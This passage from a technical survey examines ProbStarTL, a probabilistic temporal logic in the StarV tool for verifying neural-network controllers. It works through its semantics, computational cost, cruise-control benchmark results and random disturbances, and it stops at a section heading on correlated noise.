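The predicate μ_{p,q} is a linear inequality on the current state, such as pᵀx ≤ q. The formula ○φ means that φ holds at the next step, and □_I is the "always" operator, written G_I in STL. "Or" and "eventually" follow from these by negation, as in STL. Time is discrete and every interval I is finite, so a formula depends on finitely many steps.

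ProbStarTL evaluates a formula φ on a trace of ProbStars, ℛ = X₀, X₁, …, X_K, and returns a set, C(ℛ, t, φ), which represents the trajectories in the trace that satisfy φ from step t. STL, by contrast, evaluates a formula on one signal and returns a truth value or a number.

| Formula | C(ℛ, t, formula) |
|---|---|
| μ_{p,q} | Xₜ restricted to pᵀx ≤ q |
| ¬μ_{p,q} | Xₜ restricted to pᵀx > q |
| φ ∧ ψ | the intersection of the sets for φ and ψ |
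| φ ∨ ψ | their union |
| ○φ | C(ℛ, t+1, φ) |
| G_[a,b] φ | the intersection of C(ℛ, t′, φ) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F_[a,b] φ | the union of the same sets |

(Tran's slides number the steps of "always" from a to b, without adding t. Nested formulas need the addition, including the slides' own example of a gap that stays too short for the next five steps.)

The intersections must be between sets of α values, not sets of states. In the sign-flipping system, for example, the formula "always within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0.5" requires α ≥ 0.5 at step 0 and α ≤ −0.5 at step 1. No α meets both conditions, so the formula has probability zero. The states that satisfy the predicate form the interval [0.5, 1] at both steps, so intersecting the sets of states would give [0.5, 1] and wrongly suggest that many trajectories satisfy the formula. When Tran and colleagues describe the semantics as constraints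 on random variables, they mean the entries of α, which all the steps share.

The table has a rule for negating a predicate but not for negating a longer formula, so the verifier first moves negations inwards, for example by rewriting "not always" as "eventually not". A negated predicate is a strict inequality, but the difference between < and ≤ rarely matters here, because a flat boundary has probability zero. It can matter when the quantity in the predicate is constant across a whole branch. If a final ReLU sets the braking command to exactly zero on some branch, every point in that branch satisfies "braking ≥ 0" but none satisfies "braking > 0", so the two probabilities differ by the probability of the entire branch.

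### Rewriting "until"

The grammar has no "until". According to Tran and colleagues, StarV evaluates it through an equivalent formula built from "always" and "eventually", though their tool paper does not print that formula. Since there are only finitely many steps, one way to write it is to list the steps at which ψ might become true:

φ U_[a,b] ψ = the "or", over k = a, …, b, of (G_[0,k] φ ∧ F_[k,k] ψ).

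F_[k,k] ψ means that ψ holds exactly k steps from now. Combining a single "always" with a single "eventually" would not be enough. G_[0,b] φ ∧ F_[a,b] ψ requires φ to keep holding after ψ becomes true, which is too strict. G_[0,a] φ ∧ F_[a,b] ψ is too lenient because it allows φ to fail after step a and before ψ becomes true.

This version requires φ to hold at step k as well. If φ only has to hold before that step, G_[0,k] becomes G_[0,k−1], and for k = 0 it disappears. The choice can change the probability. For "x ≤ 0 until x ≥ 0.5" within steps 0 to 1 of the sign-flipping system, the probability is zero under the stricter definition, because no state is both at most 0 and at least 0.5. Under the other definition, trajectories with α ≥ 0.5 satisfy the formula immediately and those with α ≤ −0.5 satisfy it at step 1, so the raw probability is 0.2718.

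### A probability instead of a margin

STL's robustness can be any real number, while ProbStarTL returns a probability between 0 and 1. For "eventually x ≥ 0.5", the robustness ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 over the starting states. This range shows how badly the formula can fail but not how often, because it doesn't depend on the distribution of α. But reducing the standard deviation of α from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the probability of satisfying the formula from 0.2848 to about 0.0000006, because nearly all trajectories then start too close to zero.

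The probability does not depend on the margin, so a trajectory that reaches 0.5001 counts as much as one that reaches 1. An engineer who needs both the probability and the margin can tighten the predicates. When negations apply only to predicates, the robustness of a formula is at least m exactly when the formula still holds after every predicate is made stricter by m. For m = 0.2, the example becomes "eventually x ≥ 0.7", whose probability given the input set is 0.1215. Repeating this for several values of m gives the distribution of the robustness.

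*pacSTL* (2025) also notes that standard STL cannot incorporate uncertainty, but it still measures satisfaction by robustness. It computes an interval of robustness values and gives a probabilistic guarantee for that interval.

StarV computes the trace before it processes the formula, so the same trace can be reused for many formulas. StarTL, a version of the logic for ordinary stars, was still under development when Tran and colleagues described the tool.

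### From the formula to polytopes

StarV first converts a formula into what Tran and colleagues call an abstract disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a conjunction of predicates at particular steps. This form is abstract because it depends only on the formula. StarV then applies it to a trace to produce a computable disjunctive normal form, in which every predicate is an inequality on α.

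Tran illustrates the logic with a formula about the cruise controller:

F_[0,T] (D_rel ≤ d_safe ∧ G_[0,5] D_rel ≤ d_safe), where d_safe = 10 + 1.4·v_ego.

Let bₖ stand for "the gap is too short at step k". "Eventually" contributes one alternative for each step from 0 to T, and "always" contributes six conditions to each alternative. The abstract form is therefore

(b₀ ∧ b₁ ∧ … ∧ b₅) ∨ (b₁ ∧ b₂ ∧ … ∧ b₆) ∨ … ∨ (b_T ∧ … ∧ b_{T+5}).

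With T = 10, it has 11 alternatives and refers to steps 0 to 15. The first D_rel ≤ d_safe in the formula is redundant, because the window from 0 to 5 already includes the current step.

This formula describes a failure in which the gap becomes too short at some time and stays too short for the next five steps. Tran instead writes that *if* the cars are too close, they stay too close for five steps, which would be G_[0,T] (D_rel ≤ d_safe ⟹ G_[0,5] D_rel ≤ d_safe). For a controller that never lets the gap become too short, the printed formula has probability 0 and the "if" version has probability 1, given the input set. Readers therefore have to interpret the results using the printed formula, for which a low probability is good.

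StarV turns each bₖ into a linear inequality on α, branch by branch, using the same substitution as in the yes-or-no check. Each alternative Sᵢ is then the branch's own predicate plus six more inequalities, with the same Gaussian on α. This makes each Sᵢ a ProbStar, so the integration methods for single ProbStars apply to it directly. The yes-or-no check only tests whether any piece of the negated formula is non-empty, while computing a probability also requires the size of each piece and of the overlaps.

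In the sign-flipping system, the abstract form of "eventually x ≥ 0.5" is x₀ ≥ 0.5 ∨ x₁ ≥ 0.5. The controller's ReLU neurons produce two branches.

| Branch | Piece for x₀ ≥ 0.5 | Piece for x₁ ≥ 0.5 | Raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1 | empty | 0.1359 |
| −1 ≤ α ≤ 0 | empty | −1 ≤ α ≤ −0.5 | 0.1359 |

Adding the two branches gives 0.2718 again.

### Pieces that overlap

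Within a branch, the pieces may have trajectories in common. In the cruise control formula, a gap that is too short for seven steps in a row satisfies two neighbouring alternatives. For n pieces, the exact algorithm uses inclusion-exclusion:

Pr(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) = Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ) − Σ Pr(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ) + Σ Pr(Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ ∩ Sₖ) − … ± Pr(S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ).

The second sum covers each pair once, the third covers each triple once, and so on. An intersection of polytopes is also a polytope, defined by all the inequalities of the polytopes being intersected, so each term is the probability of a single ProbStar.

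The sign-flipping system shows the effect of overlap if its controller is written as u = −2x instead of with two ReLU neurons. The trajectories are the same, but a linear controller never splits the star, so there is only one branch. The formula "eventually x ≥ −0.5" has the pieces α ≥ −0.5 and α ≤ 0.5, each with raw probability 0.8186. Their sum, 1.6372, counts the overlap, −0.5 ≤ α ≤ 0.5, twice. Subtracting the overlap's probability, 0.6827, leaves 0.9545, which is the whole input probability because every trajectory satisfies the formula.

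### Bounds from fewer integrals

The approximate algorithm avoids the higher terms. According to Tran and colleagues, it computes a lower and an upper bound from the computable normal form. Tran gives the lower bound, which is the probability of the largest piece. Neither Tran's slides nor the tool paper prints a formula for the upper bound. One valid choice is the sum of the pieces' probabilities, capped at the probability π of the branch:

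maxᵢ Pr(Sᵢ) ≤ Pr(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) ≤ min(π, Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ)).

Both bounds need only n integrals. The lower bound is exact when one piece contains all the others, and the upper bound, the sum, is exact when no pieces overlap. Otherwise, either can be wrong by a factor of n. For "eventually x ≥ 0.5" with the linear controller, the two disjoint pieces lie on one branch, so the largest piece gives 0.1359, half the true value. With the ReLU controller, each branch has a single non-empty piece, so taking the largest piece on each branch and adding the results gives the exact 0.2718. It is therefore important to apply the lower bound to each branch before adding, rather than take the largest piece overall.

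"Eventually" formulas often lie near the other extreme. A car that is too close at one step is usually still too close 0.1 seconds later. Suppose a branch has probability 0.5, and on it the gap is too short either at all 21 steps from 0 to 20 or at none. Suppose the first case has probability 0.1. The largest piece then gives the correct value of 0.1. The sum over the steps is 2.1, which the cap reduces to 0.5, only the probability of the branch.

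A better upper bound for "eventually p" uses the fact that if p ever holds, it either holds at step 0 or becomes true at some later step:

Pr(F_[0,T] p) ≤ Pr(p₀) + Σₖ Pr(pₖ and not pₖ₋₁), for k = 1, …, T.

The right-hand side is the expected number of separate periods in which p holds. Computing it takes T + 1 integrals, no more than the plain sum does, and it gives exactly 0.1 in the example. It exceeds the true probability only if some trajectories leave the region and return.

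StarV may also drop unlikely branches while computing the traces. If the dropped branches have total probability q, the raw probability of the formula is at least the sum of the lower bounds over the remaining branches, and at most the sum of their upper bounds plus q. A branch dropped at step 5 adds its whole probability to q, even if the formula depends mostly on later steps, because StarV does not compute how the branch's trajectories continue.

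### Why probabilities at single steps are not enough

The probability of a temporal formula cannot in general be computed from the separate probabilities at each step, because it also depends on whether the same trajectories satisfy the predicate at different steps. The sign-flipping system and the system that keeps its state have the same reachable sets, and in both, the probability of x ≥ 0.5 given the input set is 0.1424 at each of the two steps. However, "eventually x ≥ 0.5" has probability 0.2848 in the sign-flipping system and only 0.1424 in the system that keeps its state, because there the same trajectories satisfy the predicate at both steps.

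Storing the full distribution at each step would not help. The Gaussian is symmetric about zero, so −α has the same distribution as α. The distribution of x₀ is therefore the same in both systems, and so is that of x₁. Assuming that the steps are independent would give the same wrong answer for both systems, 1 − (1 − 0.1424)² = 0.2645. The single-step probabilities alone imply only that the answer lies between 0.1424 and 0.2848, and the two systems are at opposite ends of that range.

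### The cost of the normal form

Inclusion-exclusion on n pieces has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms. "Eventually within steps 0 to 20, p" has 21 alternatives, so each branch may need 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 integrals. At one millisecond per integral, one branch would take about 35 minutes.

Numerical error grows as well. If every integral has an absolute error of up to 10⁻⁷, the errors of two million terms can total 0.2. Bounding the relative error of each term instead does not solve this, because the terms alternate in sign and large ones cancel. In the example where the gap is too short at all 21 steps or at none, each of the 352,716 intersections of ten pieces has probability 0.1. Together they contribute about −35,000 to a sum that equals 0.1, so each term would have to be accurate to many digits.

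For this formula, though, there is no need for inclusion-exclusion. If p is a single linear inequality, the trajectories that never satisfy it form one polytope, with 21 inequalities added to those of the branch. One integral gives the probability of that polytope, and subtracting it from the probability of the branch gives the answer. If the event is very rare, the subtraction takes the difference of two nearly equal numbers and can lose all its accuracy. It is then safer to sort the trajectories by the first step at which p holds:

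Pr(F_[0,20] p) = Σₖ Pr(not p₀, …, not pₖ₋₁, pₖ), for k = 0, …, 20.

These 21 pieces are disjoint polytopes and all the terms are positive, so adding them does not increase the relative error. Neither Tran's slides nor the tool paper mentions either shortcut.

Nesting temporal operators makes the normal form grow. The formula G_[0,10] F_[0,5] p requires that, for each step from 0 to 10, p holds at that step or one of the next five. Each of these 11 requirements can be met at six steps, so expanding the formula gives 6¹¹ = 362,797,056 conjunctions. Most are redundant because the formula depends only on steps 0 to 15. For example, p₅ ∧ p₁₀ is enough to satisfy it, so any longer conjunction that includes both can be deleted. After all such deletions, 87 conjunctions remain, which is few enough to store but far too many for inclusion-exclusion.

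The negated formula is much smaller. It holds when p fails for six steps in a row, starting at some step from 0 to 10, which gives 11 conjunctions of six inequalities. Inclusion-exclusion then has at most 2,047 terms, and many of these cancel. For example, the runs of failures starting at steps 0 and 5 together cover steps 0 to 10. Adding the run that starts at step 2 covers no new steps, so the terms for {0, 5} and {0, 2, 5} have the same probability and opposite signs.

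| Formula | Conjunctions | Terms per branch | Conjunctions when negated | Terms per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G_[0,20] p | 1 | 1 | 21 | 2,097,151 |
| F_[0,20] p | 21 | 2,097,151 | 1 | 1 |
| G_[0,10] F_[0,5] p | 87 | about 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 11 | 2,047 |

A verifier can therefore save a lot of work by expanding both the formula and its negation and integrating over the smaller one. This helps less with formulas that combine both patterns. "G_[0,10] F_[0,5] p and F_[0,10] G_[0,5] q" has up to 957 conjunctions, and its negation has 98. For these, a verifier could cut the pieces until they no longer overlap. To remove S₁ from S₂, it takes the part of S₂ that violates the first inequality of S₁, then the part that satisfies the first and violates the second, and so on. If S₁ has r inequalities, this produces at most r disjoint polytopes. Repeating this for every pair of pieces can still produce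 a very large number of polytopes, and the bounds that take less computation may then be the only practical option.

These are worst-case counts. Real traces often need far fewer integrals because many pieces are empty on a given branch, as in the sign-flipping system, and one linear program can detect an empty piece. If only five of the 21 reachable sets on a branch touch the region where p holds, inclusion-exclusion has at most 31 terms there. The total number of integrals still grows in proportion to the number of branches, so a formula that needs 2,047 integrals per branch needs about ten million on 5,000 branches.

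The number of state variables matters much less, because the integrals are over α, not the states. Tran and colleagues used ProbStarTL on nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions. These systems have no neural network, so they produce no ReLU splits. The analysis computes the trace by simulation with a Krylov subspace method, which approximates the evolution of a large linear system within a much smaller space. It also projects the state space to save memory. A predicate on one output adds one inequality to the polytope at each step, just as it would in a system with two state variables.

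## What have the closed-loop experiments shown?

The main closed-loop test of ProbStarTL is adaptive cruise control. Tran and colleagues compared ProbStarTL with the neurosymbolic method of Hashemi and colleagues, which bounds a formula's robustness instead of computing the probability that the formula is satisfied. Both methods indicate that the controller keeps a safe gap from every starting state in the set, and ProbStarTL was about 8 to 15 times faster. But the formula in that test is easy to satisfy. For a harder formula, Tran presented probabilities that cannot all be right if they describe the same system.

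### The cruise-control benchmark

The plant has six state variables, which are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The lead car receives a constant braking command of −2, so its acceleration settles towards −2 metres per second squared. Over five seconds, its speed falls from about 32 to about 23 metres per second. The acceleration a of the following car responds to the network's command u with a short lag:

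da/dt = −2a + 2u.

The network has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars.

The system comes from an annual comparison of verification tools. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give its starting set, which is also the one that Hashemi and colleagues used:

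| Quantity | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The competition's version includes air drag, which makes the plant nonlinear. ProbStarTL requires a linear plant, so its results must be for a model without drag. At these speeds, drag changes a car's position by about half a metre over five seconds if its commands stay the same. That is small compared with the safety margins in this test, but the verification does not cover the effect of drag.

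The formula is the recovery requirement from the neurosymbolic study. Whenever the gap is shorter than 10 + 1.4·v_ego, it must exceed 12 + 1.4·v_ego within three steps. Tran and colleagues ran both methods for four values of T, the number of time steps, on an eight-core desktop computer.

| T | ProbStarTL: probability | Time | Neurosymbolic: robustness (m) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 s | 26.91 to 48.22 | 13.5 s |
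| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 s | 26.91 to 48.22 | 76.0 s |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 s | 26.91 to 48.22 | 137.2 s |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 s | 24.06 to 44.32 | 356.7 s |

StarV returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability, and here the two agree to four digits every time.

The robustness ranges come mostly from the starting gaps. At step 0, the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart and the required gap is 52 to 52.28 metres, so the margin is between 26.72 and 48 metres. The lead car starts about 2 metres per second faster, so after one step the margin grows to about 26.9 to 48.2 metres, matching the first three rows. The evaluation seems to start at step 1, since including step 0 would lower the minimum to 26.72. By T = 50, the lead car has slowed enough for the smallest margin to occur late in the run.

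### What the probability of 0.9512 means

The robustness is positive everywhere in the starting set, so no start in the set violates the formula. The probability of 0.9512 therefore does not imply a failure rate of almost five percent. The missing probability most likely belongs to starting states outside the set.

The StarV paper does not give the initial distribution, but the number itself is a clue. Only four of the six state variables vary at the start. If each is an independent Gaussian cut off at 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its mean, the input probability is

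(Φ(2.5) − Φ(−2.5))⁴ = 0.98758⁴ = 0.9512.

No cut-off at a multiple of half a standard deviation gives this value with one, two, three or five variables. Under this reading, the lead car's starting position has a mean of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 4 metres, and each car's speed has a standard deviation of 0.04 metres per second.

StarV's results on ACAS Xu support this interpretation. On one network, all 500 output sets violate the property, and the violation probability StarV computes equals the input probability, while random sampling inside the input set gives 1. If 0.9512 is also a raw probability, dividing it by the input probability gives 1, which matches the neurosymbolic result. This is still an inference, because the distribution is unconfirmed.

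If the starting state can also fall outside the set, the probability of satisfying the formula is between 0.9512 and 1.

### What the comparison measures

The robustness of 24 metres at T = 50 measures the controller's margin, whereas ProbStarTL's probability would be the same if the smallest margin were one centimetre. An engineer choosing between two controllers that never fail would therefore have to compare their margins. The probability is more useful when some starts satisfy the formula and others violate it, which does not happen in this benchmark.

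The formula also barely tests how ProbStarTL handles temporal operators. It can be satisfied at each step in five ways: the gap is long enough at that step, or it exceeds the larger threshold at that step or one of the next three. Over 51 steps, writing out every combination would give 5⁵¹ conjunctions, or about 4 × 10³⁵. But every trajectory here satisfies one of them, "the gap is never too short". On each branch, that conjunction has the same probability as the whole branch, so the lower and upper bounds are equal. Verification could take much longer for a formula that different trajectories satisfy in different ways.

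ProbStarTL's speed advantage also depends on whether Tran and colleagues ran the neurosymbolic method with exact or approximate stars, which they do not state. In Hashemi and colleagues' test on the linear cruise model, with a smaller controller, the approximate version was about 25 times faster than the exact one and gave the same lower bound. The two studies used different computers and controllers, so their times do not show which method is faster overall. But if Tran and colleagues used exact stars, the approximate version might have proved the same formula in much less than 357 seconds, and perhaps in less than ProbStarTL's 29. Bardh Hoxha and Georgios Fainekos co-wrote both papers, so the two teams were not fully separate.

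### A failure probability that falls as the window grows

Tran's February 2025 slides give results for the failure formula, which holds if the gap becomes too short at some step from 0 to T and stays too short for the next five steps.

| T | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 | 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 |

At the probability in the first row, plain simulation would need about 300 million runs, on average, to produce one failure.

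The last two rows contradict each other if they describe the same system. Every trajectory that satisfies the formula with T = 20 also satisfies it with T = 30, because the longer window contains the shorter one. So the probability at T = 30 must be at least 0.01902, but the stated upper bound is 0.0125. A controller that later restores the gap cannot explain the drop, because the earlier failure still satisfies the formula.

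Tran's slides do not explain the difference. Someone may have swapped the last two results, since switching them back would make the probabilities rise with T, as they should. The columns might also describe different starting distributions or controllers. Or StarV may have dropped more low-probability branches in the longer run and left their total probability out of the upper bound. Longer runs split more often, so more branches can fall below the threshold. To account for the gap between the rows, the dropped branches would have to contain failures with a total probability of at least 0.0065.

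The set-up in the slides must also differ from the one in the comparison with the neurosymbolic method. In that comparison, the robustness range implies that the gap never becomes too short, so the failure formula would have probability zero. The slides may use a shorter starting gap, a slower lead car or another controller. In the 2020 NNV study, for example, the cars started about 20 to 40 metres closer together, and a slow lead car made the system unsafe.

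Simulation could settle the question with little computation. With 10,000 runs from the initial distribution, an estimate of a probability near 0.019 has a standard error of about 0.0014, small enough to distinguish 0.019 from 0.012. Checking both windows on the same trajectories would also show whether any failures had been missed.

The StarV paper compares some probabilities with random sampling, but only for the ACAS Xu networks without a control loop. In two of the three examples it shows, every input violates the property, and the methods agree once the input probability is taken into account. In the third, the computed violation probability is 9.07 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing by the input probability of 0.9866 gives 9.19 × 10⁻⁶, so ten million samples should contain about 92 violations. The reported sampling estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to four violations.

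Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference of that size. The two calculations may have used different distributions, or one of them may contain an error. Tran and colleagues describe their results as consistent with three other verifiers, but those tools only report whether a violation exists, so they cannot show whether its probability is 9 × 10⁻⁶ or 4 × 10⁻⁷. This example is also the only one of the three that tests how well the method calculates a small probability, which is its main task if it is meant to find rare failures.

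### Emergency braking

Tran and colleagues say StarV can also quantitatively verify temporal properties of an emergency braking system, but the tool paper gives no probabilities or running times for it. Only the car's initial speed and distance from the obstacle vary, so exact ProbStars would need integrals over just two variables. These integrals are easy to compute, but the analysis must first find all the branches, which took almost 14 minutes in the 2019 braking study.

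The faster approximate scheme from that study cannot fully replace the exact one. Its boxes use new predicate variables at every step, so the Gaussian distribution over starting states no longer determines how likely each point in a box is. The boxes could still show that the car is safe from every starting state in the set, but if they overlapped the unsafe region, they would not give the probability of a collision.

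### Large linear systems

Tran and colleagues' nine linear systems, with up to 10,000 dimensions, test whether ProbStar traces scale to large plants rather than to many ReLU branches. For a plant dx/dt = Ax, the state at time t is exp(At)·x₀. With 10,000 state variables, the matrix exp(At) has 100 million entries and takes about 800 megabytes to store in double precision. Star sets make it unnecessary to compute the whole matrix.

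1. Write the starting set as x₀ = c + Vα.
2. Simulate the system once from the centre c and once from each column of V. Since the system is linear, the results are the centre and generators at time t.
3. For each simulation, build a small space from the starting vector v and the vectors Av, A²v and so on. This is a Krylov subspace.
4. Replace A with its small counterpart on that subspace, compute the exponential of the small matrix, and convert the result back into an approximation of exp(At)·v.
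5. Keep only the combinations of state variables that appear in the formula.

If the starting set has five predicate variables, the method needs six simulations, however many state variables there are. Each multiplication by A is also quick when most of A's entries are zero, as they often are in models of large structures or circuits. Tran and colleagues based the method on work by Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019) on affine systems with up to a billion dimensions.

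The StarV paper does not list the nine systems, their formulas or the computed probabilities. Its claim is therefore about feasibility, and readers cannot tell how time and accuracy change with dimension. Even good results on these systems would not imply that StarV can analyse a neural network controller for a 10,000-dimensional plant. If thousands of state variables were uncertain at the start, each would need its own predicate variable, which would increase both the number of simulations and the dimension of the integrals.

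### Verification while the system is running

The experiments so far analyse a system before anyone uses it. A runtime verifier instead repeats a short analysis during operation, starting from the latest measurements. It can therefore start from a much smaller set of possible states, but it must finish before the measurements are out of date.

Suppose a robot detects a person 3 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The person is approaching at 1 metre per second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. If the speed stays constant and the two errors are independent, the distance after two seconds has mean 1 metre and standard deviation √(0.1² + (2 × 0.2)²) = 0.41 metres. The probability that the person is then within half a metre is about 11 percent. Checking a requirement that covers several future instants would involve the same two random variables at every step,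 the kind of calculation ProbStarTL performs.

Tran and colleagues cite two studies that use perception data in this way, one on people and robots sharing construction sites (Pramanik and colleagues, 2024) and one on vehicles (Brown and colleagues, 2025). The method obtains a linear model of the person's or vehicle's motion from LiDAR and camera data, so no one has to build one by hand. Its probabilities are only as accurate as that model. Someone who suddenly stops or turns may leave the predicted set even if the verifier has calculated the probabilities correctly.

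As of the 2025 tool paper, this work was not yet fully part of StarV, and its interface to the Robot Operating System, a widely used robot software framework, was still under development. The published cruise-control analysis is also too slow to use directly at runtime. It took 1.8 seconds to analyse ten steps, which represent one second of driving, and 29 seconds to analyse 50 steps, which represent five. Predicting the path of a simple linear motion model should be much faster than analysing the whole cruise-control loop, because a linear model needs no ReLU splits.

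### Which tools support temporal formulas?

StarV supports temporal formulas through ProbStarTL for feedforward controllers with discrete-time linear plants. The non-probabilistic StarTL was still unfinished in 2025, so someone who only wants a yes-or-no answer must supply a distribution or use another tool.

NNV supports a wider range of plants, including nonlinear and hybrid ones, but the supported analyses listed for its latest version do not include temporal logic. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, robustness, fairness, changes to network weights and probabilistic verification, along with properties written in VNNLIB, a standard format for conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. The probabilistic mode relies on sampled runs of a network and does not compute the probability that a temporal formula holds when the input is Gaussian.

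| Tool or method | Temporal formulas | Plants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarV (2025) | ProbStarTL | Linear, discrete-time | Probability or bounds on it |
| Neurosymbolic method, with stars | Bounded STL | Linear or learned ReLU model | Range of robustness |
| NNV3 (2026) | None listed | Linear, nonlinear and hybrid | Reachable sets and checks on them |

An NNV3 user could still check a simple "always" requirement by checking a safety condition at every step. For more complex formulas, the user could unroll the loop and attach a formula network, as Hashemi and colleagues did, since NNV can analyse ReLU networks. The user would have to build the combined network separately, because the tool's listed specification options don't include this method.

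Other researchers have concentrated on simpler properties. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report results from the 2025 competition for five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) on 12 benchmarks. StarV did not take part, so the competition did not independently test its speed or probabilities. The cruise-control benchmark requires the car to keep a safe gap for five seconds. Another requires a cart with a rotating weight to stay inside a box for 20 seconds under one controller, and to reach a target within five seconds under two others. A third requires a small vehicle to reach a target within ten seconds. In STL, each of these requirements is a single "always" or "eventually" formula, without the nesting that makes the recovery requirement harder.

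Some of these tools already compute information that a temporal verifier could use. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which express later states as functions of earlier ones with a bounded error. If the tool kept track of how those functions depend on the starting state throughout the run, they could support the dependency-preserving analysis that Kochdumper and Bak describe for nonlinear plants.

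The competition also shows how differences in modelling can affect a comparison. Most of the tools hold the network's command constant between samples, as a digital controller does. immrax currently models the command as changing continuously with the state, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two benchmarks to this choice. A shared benchmark for temporal formulas would therefore have to specify the controller's timing as well as the plant, the starting set and the formula. For ProbStarTL, it would also have to specify the initial distribution and whether the result is a raw or a conditional probability.

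## What changes when random disturbances enter at every step?

In the cruise-control tests, only the starting state is random. The lead car brakes by a constant command, and each start leads to only one possible run. On a real road, the driver ahead varies the pedal pressure slightly from moment to moment, and wind and bumps disturb both cars. New disturbances enter at every step, so two runs from the same start can differ, and the start alone no longer determines whether a formula holds.

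### Disturbance variables

With noise, the linear plant becomes

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Ewₖ₊₁,

where wₖ₊₁ is a vector of d random numbers and the matrix E sets how strongly each one affects the state. The ProbStar form can represent this. Suppose that on one branch the states are c + Vα and the commands are c̃ + Ṽα. The next ProbStar uses the longer vector (α, wₖ₊₁). Its centre is Ac + Bc̃, its generator matrix is [AV + BṼ, E], and its predicate adds limits on wₖ₊₁. Earlier ProbStars in the trace get columns of zeros for the new variables. Unlike the variables that the triangle relaxation adds, a noise variable has a distribution, so the probability of a polytope is still well defined.

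Each choice of α and w₁, …, w_T determines the whole run, so the satisfaction set is still a union of polytopes, and the verifier can compute its probability as before.

Suppose noise affects the first step of the sign-flipping system, so that x₀ = α and x₁ = −α + w. Let α ~ N(0, 0.5²) and w ~ N(0, 0.1²) be independent, with no truncation for now. Without the noise, "eventually within steps 0 to 1, x ≥ 0.5" has probability 2(1 − Φ(1)) = 0.3173. With it, x₁ has variance 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 and standard deviation 0.5099, which gives

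Pr(x₀ ≥ 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1) = 0.1587
Pr(x₁ ≥ 0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.5/0.5099) = 0.1634.

Both can happen only if α is at least 0.5 and w is at least 0.5 + α. That requires w ≥ 1, ten standard deviations from its mean, so the probability of both is negligible. The formula therefore has probability 0.1587 + 0.1634 = 0.3221.

The noise raises the probability because it spreads x₁ out, and the threshold of 0.5 lies in the tail. The probability of meeting the opposite requirement, that x stays below 0.5 at both steps, falls from 0.6827 to 0.6779.

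### More variables and more branches

A run of T steps has n + Td predicate variables if it starts with n uncertain quantities and each step adds d noise variables. The verifier has to evaluate its Gaussian integrals over all of them. The cruise controller starts with four uncertain quantities, so noise on the lead car's braking alone gives 54 variables over 50 steps, and noise on all six state variables gives 304. With that many variables, the choice between Genz's method and minimax tilting matters much more than it did for ACAS Xu.

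An integral can sometimes be reduced to fewer dimensions than there are variables. The condition x₁ ≥ 0.5 is one inequality in two variables, and −α + w is itself Gaussian, so a one-dimensional formula was enough. A polytope with six inequalities needs at most a six-dimensional integral, even if it has 54 variables. But limits on the noise add inequalities for every variable, and ReLU splits add more, so this shortcut often fails in practice.

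Noise also creates branches. Without it, the sign of α determines the sign of every later state in the sign-flipping system, so there are two branches however long the run is. With noise at every step, a state near zero can land on either side of zero, and every sequence of signs is possible. Ten uses of the controller give 1,024 branches, and 30 give over a billion. A verifier could merge the branches in this system because both sides of each split lead to the same command, −2x, but most controllers don't have this property. Dropping unlikely branches reduces their number but widens the bounds.

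### Probability lost by cutting off the noise

Star methods usually work with bounded sets, so each noise variable needs limits. Exact splitting could in principle run on an unbounded set, but almost every neuron in the first layer would then be uncertain.

Scalar Gaussian noise stays within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. If the steps are independent, the probability that it stays within this range for 30 steps is 0.9973³⁰, or about 0.92. An analysis limited to this range does not cover the other 8 percent of noise sequences. Wind can physically exceed these limits, so that 8 percent has to count as unknown.

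| Limit, in standard deviations | Probability lost: one noise variable, 30 steps | Probability lost: six noise variables, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

Widening the limits on the noise quickly reduces the lost probability, because a Gaussian's tails are thin. But wider noise sets let more neurons change sign, so the analysis may have to follow many more branches to recover a little probability.

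In the running example, α lies in [−1, 1] as before and w is truncated at ±0.3. The probability that both inputs fall within these bounds is 0.9545 × 0.9973 = 0.9519, and the formula has raw probability 0.2757. Counting the remaining 0.0481 as unknown gives a range from 0.2757 to 0.3238, which contains the untruncated value of 0.3221.

The lower end of such a range relies on the rule that if a formula holds everywhere in a set, its probability is at least that of the set. *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications* (2026) states this rule for independent parameters that stay constant during a run. The rule also applies to independent noise if we treat each wₖ as a separate parameter drawn before the run begins. The set's probability falls with each added step because every noise value must lie within the covered range, so even a proof that covers all scalar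 noise within three standard deviations for 30 steps guarantees a probability of only 0.92.

### Correlated and non-Gaussian noise

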